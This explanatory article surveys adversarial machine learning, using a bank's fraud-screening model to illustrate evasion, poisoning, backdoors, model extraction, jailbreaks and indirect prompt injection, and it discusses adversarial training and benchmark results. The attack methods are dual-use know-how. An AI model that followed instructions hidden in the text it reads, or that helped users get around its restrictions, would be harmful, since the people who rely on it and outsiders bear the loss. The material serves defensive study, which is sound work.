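# Adversarial robustness as a defence of machine learning systems against sabotage, fraud and espionage

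## What do sabotage, fraud and espionage mean when the target is a machine learning model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data, so an attacker can change what they do by tampering with the training data or choosing inputs carefully, without breaking into any computer. Adversarial robustness is the usual name for resistance to such attacks. The term has a strict meaning and a loose one, and people who recommend robustness as a defence do not always say which they mean.

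In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the literature at more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Their taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the model itself. It leaves out ordinary computer crime, such as breaking into a server to steal a model file, because the defences against that are the same ones that protect any other file.

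### Models, training and deployment

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its parameters, which are numbers, sometimes many billions of them, determine what it computes. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets them. It runs the model on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times. In supervised learning, each example carries a label, which is the right answer. The developer then tests the model on examples kept back from training and, if the results are good enough, deploys it to handle new inputs that have no labels. Many companies keep retraining a deployed model on fresh data, which gives whoever produces that data some influence over the next version.

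A classifier assigns its input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". A language model produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two separately, as predictive AI and generative AI, because the attacks on them differ.

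### A bank and three attackers

Suppose a bank screens card payments with a classifier. For each payment, the model receives the amount, the merchant, the country, the hour and a summary of the customer's recent spending. It returns a score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the payment resembles past fraud. The bank blocks payments that score above a threshold, say 0.9, and lets the rest through. This is an ordinary use of machine learning. Packt's *Attacking Models with Adversarial Machine Learning* describes card authorisation as a decision that models make within seconds, and notes that attackers exploit the reduced human involvement. Every month the bank retrains the model on recent payments, using labels from customers' complaints and from its investigators. It also runs a chat assistant for customers, built on a language model.

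The screening model can be wrong in two directions. It can pass a fraudulent payment or block an honest one.

A saboteur, such as a rival bank, wants the model to fail, preferably at a busy time like the week before Christmas. The saboteur would be satisfied if it blocked many legitimate payments, approved many fraudulent ones, or responded too slowly for a customer waiting at the till. A fraudster with stolen card numbers wants the model to approve his own payments but work well on everyone else's, because a bank that notices trouble will investigate. A spy wants the model itself, which took the bank years of data and labour to build, or the information in the customer records behind it. Espionage of this kind can succeed even when the model answers every question correctly.

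What the rival, the thief and the spy can achieve depends on what they can see, change and spend. Their aims alone call for different defences, because a measure that removes errors gives some protection against the rival and the thief but has no obvious effect on the spy.

### Where the three aims come from

The practice of sorting attacks on machine learning into sabotage, fraud and espionage goes back to Alexander Polyakov's essay *How to attack Machine Learning (Evasion, Poisoning, Inference, Trojans, Backdoors)*, published in Towards Data Science. A reading list from the publisher Packt dates the essay to 6 August 2019, and de Mello (2020), a survey of attacks based mainly on it, also credits Polyakov. Some of the text is probably a year older, because its chart of research papers stops at July 2018 and the commentary describes the end of that year as still to come.

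Polyakov had used the same words earlier in *SAP Risks*, a series on the security of SAP's business software. Polyakov (2016) began with the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. He wrote that in discussions with senior executives these become espionage, sabotage and fraud. The two lists do not match item by item. Polyakov's (2017) example of sabotage in *SAP Risks* is an attacker who halts the systems of a bank or a retailer, which is a loss of availability. In Infosec Institute's *SAP Risks*, fraud becomes possible when an insider or an intruder holds more privileges than the job requires, which is closer to a loss of integrity. The three terms started as a way of telling managers what an attack would do to their business, and they still work well for that.

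The division into sabotage, fraud and espionage works less well for sorting techniques. Polyakov's grid, which de Mello reproduces, sorts attacks by these three aims and by whether they happen during training or use. Poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) appears under all three aims. Evasion (altering an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong) appears under sabotage and fraud. Backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and triggers later) appear under sabotage only. That last placement is hard to defend, because a backdoor that passed any payment with a certain odd combination of amount and merchant would be far more useful to a thief than to a rival intent on sabotage.

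Poisoning can also be a form of espionage, as Polyakov's example shows. A person who wants to know how a social network decides which users are pregnant can search for nappies and see whether she starts to get advertisements for expectant mothers. She feeds the system data to learn how it works, not to damage it.

Adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses somebody else's model for the attacker's own task, fits the categories of sabotage, fraud and espionage least well. In the experiment behind the idea, which De Mello describes, Elsayed and colleagues took networks that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and made them count squares. Each input was a small pattern of white squares on black, surrounded by specially computed noise. The noise made the network output "tench" for one square and "goldfish" for two, so anyone with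 the key could convert the labels to numbers. The researchers also got the same networks to recognise handwritten digits and classify small photographs from a different collection.

Polyakov's Towards Data Science essay calls this the "most realistic scenario of a sabotage attack on the AI model", but the network still labels other people's photographs as well as it did before, and its parameters have not changed. The owner loses computing time, because attackers could, as Polyakov suggests, run their own tasks on a public image-recognition service. This resembles theft, and would become sabotage only if the attackers' tasks crowded out the owner's. Neither Polyakov nor de Mello reports that happening.

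In *Anti-adversarial machine learning defences start to take root* (TechCentral.ie, November 2020), the technology writer James Kobielus also linked sabotage, fraud and espionage to attacks on machine learning. He discussed four tactics from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations had just released. Two of them are evasion and poisoning. The third, functional extraction, builds a working copy of a model by querying it, and the fourth, model inversion, recovers the features behind a model and, through them, private training data. Kobielus called all four "potential tools for perpetrating fraud, espionage, or sabotage", without matching each to a particular aim. This is less tidy than Polyakov's grid but probably more accurate, because an attacker can, as Kobielus notes, use an extracted copy to prepare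 further attacks on the original. In the bank's case, espionage would then be the first stage of the theft.

### NIST's objectives

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the property of the system that the attacker tries to violate, rather than by what the attacker hopes to gain. For predictive systems they name three objectives. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform against its purpose and produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information, which may be about the training data or the model's parameters and design. Specialists in traditional computer security would call this last objective a breach of "confidentiality", but machine learning researchers use "privacy" for both kinds of leak. For generative systems the taxonomy adds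 misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets round the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use.

| NIST objective | Nearest aim | At the bank | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Sabotage | The rival makes the model too slow, or too inaccurate overall, to be of use | A saboteur may prefer a few well-chosen errors, which violate integrity |
| Integrity violation | Fraud | The thief's payments pass as honest | The attacker need not profit: a misread road sign can cause a crash and earn nobody anything |
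| Privacy compromise | Espionage | The spy copies the model or learns whose records trained it | The copy may be a rehearsal for fraud; theft of the model file by ordinary hacking lies outside the taxonomy |
| Misuse enablement (generative AI only) | None | A user talks the chat assistant past its restrictions | The people who suffer may have no connection with the bank or its model |

Vassilev and colleagues treat poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy as an attack on availability, even if the model still answers promptly, on the reasonable ground that a service nobody can rely on is as good as absent. Lecture slides from Northeastern University use scale to separate attacks on integrity, which target a small set of inputs, from attacks on availability, which target the entire model. By that rule, a rival who gets one competitor's shop blocked has attacked integrity, and a rival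 who gets half the country's payments blocked has attacked availability, though both acts are sabotage.

NIST's version is more useful for choosing defences, because the bank can observe a violated property but seldom a motive. If legitimate payments start to fail, the engineers know the outputs are wrong long before they know who is responsible or why. Polyakov's terms are more useful for deciding how much to spend, because a determined saboteur may continue an attack that a thief would abandon as unprofitable.

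Reprogramming is also hard to place in this scheme. The NIST taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for it. It resembles misuse enablement, but that category requires the attacker to get round a technical restriction, and an image classifier that accepts any picture has no such restriction.

### Why jailbreaks do not fit

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the restrictions on what a language model will write. Suppose a customer gets a bank's chat assistant to write a persuasive letter that asks pensioners for their card details. The losses fall on the pensioners, who have never used the assistant. The assistant keeps running, so the customer has not sabotaged it, and the customer has not cheated the bank or obtained its secrets.

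The case could be classed as fraud because of the letter's purpose, but the model's role differs from its role in the thief's fraud. The thief deceives the model, and the bank and its cardholders bear the loss from its mistake. Here the customer uses the model as an instrument. Much the same attack could have been used to get instructions for making a weapon, which we would not think of calling fraud. The terms sabotage, fraud and espionage all imply that the attacker is opposed to the owner and the people who rely on the system. In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user of the system, and the harm falls on strangers.

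Vassilev and colleagues give misuse its own heading, although a jailbreak could reasonably be called an integrity violation, since the developer trained the assistant to refuse and it did not. They distinguish misuse by the attacker's aim rather than the method, as some jailbreaks are found by the same kind of automated search that finds misleading inputs for classifiers. In prompt injection, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in text it reads. Their index lists this attack under availability, integrity and privacy, but not under misuse.

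### Two meanings of robustness

In the strict sense, adversarial robustness is a property of a model and its inputs. A model *f* is robust at an input *x* with correct label *y* if *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ in Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make. For the bank, Δ might include moving a payment to another hour or splitting it among several shops, but exclude anything that would turn it into an honest payment. The definition is demanding because a single successful change violates it. It does not cover changes outside Δ, how the model came by its parameters, or what an observer might learn from its answers.

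In its broad sense, robustness covers all of that. Vassilev and colleagues refer to systems that can "withstand these security and privacy challenges, a property often known as robustness", where the challenges range from corrupted training data to the extraction of sensitive information.

The claim that adversarial robustness defends machine learning against sabotage, fraud and espionage can use "robustness" in either the broad or the strict sense. The broad claim is true by definition, since a system that withstands attacks withstands these three, but it doesn't help the bank decide what to build. The claim could be false if robustness is meant strictly, and espionage gives a reason to doubt it. A spy can copy the model by sending it ordinary payments, without manipulating anything, and a strictly robust model will answer each query correctly.

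TechCentral.ie's article shifts from security in the broad sense to robustness in the strict sense. Kobielus lists extraction and inversion among the threats, and his advice includes code review and audit logs, which are broader security measures. For the model itself, however, he tells developers to generate adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) as part of training, and to test how robust their applications' inferences are against adversarial inputs. This advice concerns robustness in the strict sense, although half of the threats he lists are attempts to obtain information.

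## What can an attacker see, change and spend?

Whether the bank's payment model is robust depends on who is attacking it. Security engineers describe the attacker in a threat model, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines as a profile of the attacker's motivation and capabilities. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) measures the security of any system against such a profile, so a system that is secure against one attacker can be defenceless against another.

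A usable threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what he knows, when he acts, what he can alter and what he is willing to spend. Where the facts are uncertain, Barreno and colleagues overestimate the attacker, as is customary in computer security. They assume he knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training data.

### Knowledge and timing

In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters, or he might know which features the developers compute from raw data. Knowledge of those features matters in finance.

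White-box access seems unlikely for a bank, and Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it mainly as a test against the worst case. Papernot and colleagues give a more practical reason: companies compress models and install them on phones, where an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer them. The bank would run that risk if it moved its screening model into its app.

Researchers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box inconsistently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) uses the term if the attacker knows the algorithm or can read the source code. NIST would class many of these attacks as grey-box, so the meaning of a vendor's assurance that a product withstands black-box attacks depends on which definition the vendor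 uses.

Black-box attackers also differ in how much they learn from each query. Some services return a score, which shows the attacker whether each change brings him closer to his goal. The bank's customers see only "approved" or "declined". That makes the search harder, but some methods need only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop the attack on it, and then try it on the real model. A bank would probably notice a thousand odd card payments, though an online image service might not notice a thousand queries.

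Timing matters because attacks on training need different access from attacks on a deployed model. The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that a defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them, while one who moves first has to withstand whatever the attacker invents afterwards. The bank is in both positions, because it retrains every month and the thief can adapt to each new version.

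### NIST's six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. One is control of training data, which lets an attacker poison the data by inserting or modifying examples. Poisoning can lower the model's overall accuracy, change its answers on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. Anyone whose payments are used in the bank's monthly retraining has a little of this control.

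The "label limit" entry is a restriction on the attacker, who can choose the labels on his examples in ordinary poisoning but not in clean-label poisoning. The bank takes some labels from customers' complaints, so a customer can choose the label on his own payment by falsely reporting it as fraud. If investigators checked every complaint, he would be limited to clean-label poisoning.

An attacker who controls the model can change its parameters directly. He might supply a model that already contains a backdoor, or send harmful updates in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training program or a library it uses, particularly when the model's owner pays somebody else to do the training.

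An attacker who controls test data can manipulate the inputs the deployed model receives, which makes evasion possible. Backdoor poisoning usually requires control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and present it later.

An attacker with query access can attempt black-box evasion, attacks that make the model waste time and energy, and privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge, such as model extraction and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). Permission to read the code, data or parameters can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one, though it is not one of the six capabilities.

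An attacker can do most of this without breaking in. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed 11 kinds of deliberate attack and judged that in seven, including evasion, poisoning and model extraction, the attacker does not violate the usual technical rules of access. Someone stealing a model pays with a card like any customer, so passwords and permissions do not distinguish the thief from other customers.

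### Barreno's eight classes

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes fifteen years before the current NIST taxonomy. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it exploits the model without influencing training. It violates integrity if harmful inputs get through, and availability if harmless ones are blocked or service otherwise fails. It is targeted if it concerns a particular input, and indiscriminate if it concerns a broad class of them. Two options on each axis give eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues regard each axis as a spectrum.

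Their examples come from spam filtering. Suppose a spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which reads like friendly advice. A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the advice as harmless mail, it will tend to pass the advertisement. This is a causative attack on integrity. If the spammer instead disguised the words of his advertisement and left the training alone, the attack would be exploratory. To attack availability, an attacker can send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail.

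NIST's scheme keeps much of the eight-class scheme. The causative and exploratory classes correspond to attacks at training and at deployment, and NIST also keeps the integrity and availability categories. The main addition is privacy, which covers a spy who learns from a model's correct answers, an attack that fits none of the eight classes.

The boundary between integrity and availability attacks has also changed. If a merchant gets a security filter to block visits to a competitor's web store, Barreno and colleagues call it an attack on availability because the filter turns away harmless traffic. NIST's index, however, lists poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs under integrity. The word "targeted" has two uses as well, since Vassilev and colleagues also apply it to evasion in which the attacker chooses the wrong label.

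### Work factor

Security engineers usually can't make a system perfectly secure, so they try to make attacks take more effort and money. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, apply this principle, known as work factor, to machine learning, and credit it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. A small effort by the defender should force a disproportionately large one on the attacker, and a rational thief will stop once the attack costs more than it earns.

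Evtimov and colleagues tried to attack deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeed at the first try, even when they know every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several wrong inputs. Suppose a thief needs 600 declined payments to find a combination that passes. If the bank adds a rule that freezes a card after three refusals, the thief needs 200 stolen cards.

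The rule does little against a thief with thousands of card numbers, and nothing against a spy who makes only legitimate payments. A saboteur might even benefit from it, if he can get other people's cards frozen.

The choice of inputs also matters. A thief can easily change the amount or hour of a payment, but would need months to build up a convincing spending history. Gilmer and colleagues argue similarly that an imperfect malware classifier may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. The weakness can also lie outside the model. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, it was often in the program logic that combined several models' outputs, and more accurate models would not have fixed it.

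### Does a real attacker need an imperceptible change?

Most research on adversarial robustness uses a much narrower threat model. The attacker receives an input that the model handles correctly and may alter it only slightly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reduces the threat model to a distance function and a threshold, which together define the permitted changes, and leaves out the attacker's purpose and budget.

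Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any real attackers fit this description. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker needed a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate a cropped picture. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so the messages don't have to resemble an original. An unobtrusive change often helps, but an attacker who can't make one can still try a conspicuous change.

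The thief targeting the bank is in a similar position to the spammer. Nobody compares his payment with an earlier version of it, so it only has to buy something he can resell.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the limit on the size of changes. They took the best defence then known against small changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break this defence within its size limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving every digit legible, the defended model's robustness fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across each image, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. These results show how little protection may remain outside the limit, though they don't refute the defence, whose designers never claimed to cover such changes.

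The paper also argues that many of these defences increase ordinary errors, which helps an attacker who changes nothing and waits for a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagreed in the paper. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) reply in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They acknowledge the complaint that the usual threat model is both too weak and too strong. At the bank, it is too weak because it leaves out changes the thief can make, such as doubling the amount or switching merchants. It is too strong because it includes changes to the cardholder's past spending, which he cannot alter.

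Researchers defend the focus on small changes partly on practical grounds. A proof of robustness needs an exact definition of which inputs count as similar, and nobody has a formal definition of similarity in meaning. If a second model judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both models at once. Methods for small changes can also extend to some large ones, such as rotations of an image, if researchers limit the angle instead of the change in each pixel.

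The argument that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement holds when the attacker can make those changes. If adding a penny to the amount gets a fraudulent payment approved, the thief will add the penny, and a model with that flaw cannot stop him. But the argument fails for features he cannot alter, and meeting a minimum does not make a model secure. It is less clear whether robustness to small changes carries over to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that it can, while Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that it did not for the best defences of their day.

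*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes a classification task in which robustness depends on when the attacker's measure is chosen. A small model can perform the task robustly if its developers know during training how the attacker's changes will be measured, but no small model can if the measure is chosen afterwards. The task is artificial, so it does not show that fraud screening behaves this way, but a thief does choose his changes after the bank has trained its model.

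### Three threat models for one bank

The table describes the bank's three attackers in full. The figures are invented, though the spy's budget is loosely based on an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, in which researchers recovered a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes.

| | Thief | Rival bank | Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get his own fraudulent payments approved | Get so many honest payments blocked that customers leave | Build a working copy of the model |
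| Knowledge | Black-box: sees approvals and refusals | Grey-box: runs a similar model and can guess the features | Black-box: sees approvals and refusals |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, every month | Deployment |
| Capabilities | Control of test data and query access: can set the amount, merchant and hour, but not the cardholder's history | Control of some training data and labels: can make payments from its own accounts and report them as fraud | Query access: can choose which payments to send |
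| Budget | 200 stolen cards and two weeks | 500 accounts and a year, without exposure | 2,000 small payments to a shop the spy owns, so most of the money comes back |
| Success | Approved payments worth more than the cards cost | A visible rise in blocked honest payments | A copy that agrees with the model on 95% of payments |

The bank would have to prove a different mathematical statement for each attacker. Against the thief, it would have to prove that its model *f* is robust in the strict sense, where Δ is the set of changes he can make to a payment *x*. Against the rival, let *A*(*D*) be the model that training algorithm *A* produces from data *D*. The bank would have to prove that *A*(*D*′) labels *x* correctly for every *D*′ that differs from *D* in at most, say, 1,000 records. Against the spy, it would have to prove that no method can turn 2,000 payments and their answers into a copy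 that agrees with *f* 95% of the time.

None of these statements implies another. For example, the bank could prove the statement about the thief and then publish the model's parameters on its website. The proof would still hold, because it covers every permitted change regardless of what the attacker knows, but the spy could download the whole model.

The same proof does not constrain the rival, because the rival's false complaints go into next month's training data and produce a different *f*. The bank could check that model too, but nobody yet knows the right label for a live payment, so the check could show only that small changes to the payment don't affect the model's answer. If the rival has taught the model to block an honest payment, it could pass the check by blocking slightly changed versions of that payment as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that training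 on altered inputs may harden a classifier without revealing a backdoor in its training data.

If the bank trained its model once, on records that its investigators had checked, and never retrained it, the rival's accounts would be useless, but the thief could still adjust his payments as before. A limit of 50 payments a month on each account would slow the spy down but would hardly affect a thief who needs only one large payment to go through.

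## How is a model made robust to manipulated inputs, and how robust does it become?

To prove its model robust against the thief, the bank would first have to specify Δ, the set of changes he can make. Researchers who work with images usually define Δ by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget ε, which is the largest size they allow. The strict definition of robustness then becomes

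*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Most papers measure the change to an input with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 may change every feature, but none by more than 0.2. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can change one feature by the full budget or make smaller changes to many.

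Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a model meets this condition. Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share it labels correctly when nobody has manipulated the inputs.

### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. One input scores 1.5, which is its margin. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε reduces the score most by lowering the first and third features by ε and raising the second by ε, for a total drop of 2ε + ε + 3ε = 6ε.

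If ε is 0.2, the score falls by 1.2 and the answer is still "yes". No other permitted change lowers the score more, so this proves the model is robust at that input. If ε is 0.3, the score falls by 1.8 and the answer flips. The model is robust at this input for any ε below 0.25. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit is about 0.40, which is 1.5 divided by √14, the length of the weight vector.

The damage grows with the number of input values. A picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows each colour value, scaled from 0 to 1, to change by up to 8/255. If a linear model gave every value a weight of 1 or −1, these changes could shift its score by about 96. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly.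 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists this among several explanations for their weakness, along with their reliance on features that are not robust.

### Searching for the worst change

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can instead calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the error grows as each input number increases. In the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On the linear model above, this method finds the worst change exactly.

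On a network, the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a formula for one step, which in shortened form is

δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇*L*)),

where α is the step size, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and "proj" pulls any number that has gone over budget back to the limit.

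If a search for a harmful change to an input succeeds, the model is not robust at that input. If the search fails, such a change may still exist. The robust accuracy that researchers measure by attacking a model is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack can lower.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training process. Madry and colleagues (2018) formulated this as a min-max problem:

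min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the training examples. The inner problem is the attacker's, who looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the developer's, who looks for parameters that keep even this worst loss low.

The training program takes a batch of images, makes a small random change to each, and from there runs a PGD attack, often of ten steps, against the current model. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. It has to run the attack again for the next batch, because the parameters have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

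Using a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers have tried to reduce this by using a single attack step, but that can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests of models trained this way on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 4/255, basic one-step training gave a robust accuracy of 61.58%. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell to 0.00%, but a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed this because the model still labelled 84.89% of unaltered pictures correctly. Improved one-step methods avoided the collapse and reached a robust accuracy of up to 42.43%.

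Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. A late-2020 copy of RobustBench, a leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. The model that Madry and colleagues trained has 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. When there is no attack, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary model.

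*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training as reducing the influence of "non-robust features", which suggests one reason why it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some patterns in a photograph help to predict its label but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. A model that stops using them is harder to fool but has less information to predict from. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues train with a loss called TRADES, which has a setting for the balance between ordinary and adversarial performance.

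### Defences that only looked strong

Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, researchers have proposed many alternatives, such as cleaning the input first or adding a component that stops small changes from reaching the model. Many of these did well in their designers' tests but failed when other people attacked them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, but small changes to the input could still fool the model. Suppose the developer of the linear model makes it output only "yes" or "no" instead of the score. A tiny change to a feature almost never alters that answer, so the gradient of the answer is zero and a standard gradient attack fails. But a change of 0.3 per feature still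 flips the decision, and an attacker who knows about the extra step can find that change by using the gradient of the hidden score instead. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around the obfuscation in the seven defences, and defeated six completely and one partly.

An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. After 2018, researchers increasingly accepted that new defences had to be tested against adaptive attacks. These tests can still miss weaknesses, because the person who designs the defence usually designs the attack too. That person has little incentive to keep looking for weaknesses after the first few attempts fail, and may be less practised at attacking than at defending. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

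### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An alternative is to give every defence the same strong test. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. None requires tuning for the model under test. Robust accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For the best one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, it was 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues, however, reported a gap of only about one percentage point between their own 40-step attack and AutoAttack.

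RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its 2020 list includes four published defences with accuracies between 89% and 94% on unmodified inputs, but 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

However, AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it is testing, so somebody could design a defence that makes it fail. RobustBench argues that adaptive evaluations are valuable but too slow, and impossible to standardise. It therefore excludes models that merely disable gradient attacks. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while answering. RobustBench also accepts results from better attacks. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it means the leaderboard covers only defences that are fairly easy to test.

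Some independent evidence supports the top figures on the leaderboard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives a different attack, BETA, from a revised version of the min-max problem. In 30 steps, BETA gave almost the same robust accuracies as AutoAttack on leading models from the leaderboard. This agreement makes a large hidden weakness less likely, although both attacks could miss the same one.

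Defences outside the restrictions remain hard to judge. The method that Wang published in June 2026 replaces the last layer of a network with one that compares distances to reference points, which shift with the model's own predictions. Wang acknowledges that this obscures gradients and makes the output jump suddenly, so a standard evaluation would overstate the defence's robustness. Wang therefore also tested the method against attacks developed on several substitute models, and reports that it still improves existing adversarially trained models. Wang took more care than many earlier designers, but designed both the defence and the attack, which was also true of many defences that later failed.

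Language models can now break some defences against adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well they do this. Many of its defences came from self-study material, which is probably easier to break than research code. The language models cut the accuracy of one of these from 92.7% to 0.2%, and of another from 84.6% to 0.6%. A few others stayed at around 80%, but the attacking models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be able to break those defences too.

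### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models for the same tasks. When the paper came out in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. The table gives the most robust entry for each task. CIFAR-100 is a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories, and this version of ImageNet has a thousand.

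| Task and budget | Robust accuracy of the most robust entry | Ordinary accuracy of the same entry | Ordinary accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so the two rows do not show which task is easier to defend.

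The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from about 66% in late 2020 to 75%, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model can still get a wrong answer on a quarter of the pictures. The robust model is also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 93.6% compared with 99.5%, which means it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

Part of this difference comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ordinary models' accuracies came from published sources, so differences in training methods may account for some of the loss. The loss also varies considerably, and one robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

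All four robust entries in the table use MeanSparse, a method from Amini and colleagues, and how it works gives some reason for caution. MeanSparse starts with an adversarially trained model and measures the average and spread of each internal signal over the training set. It then replaces any signal close to its average with the average itself. These small variations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.05 points.

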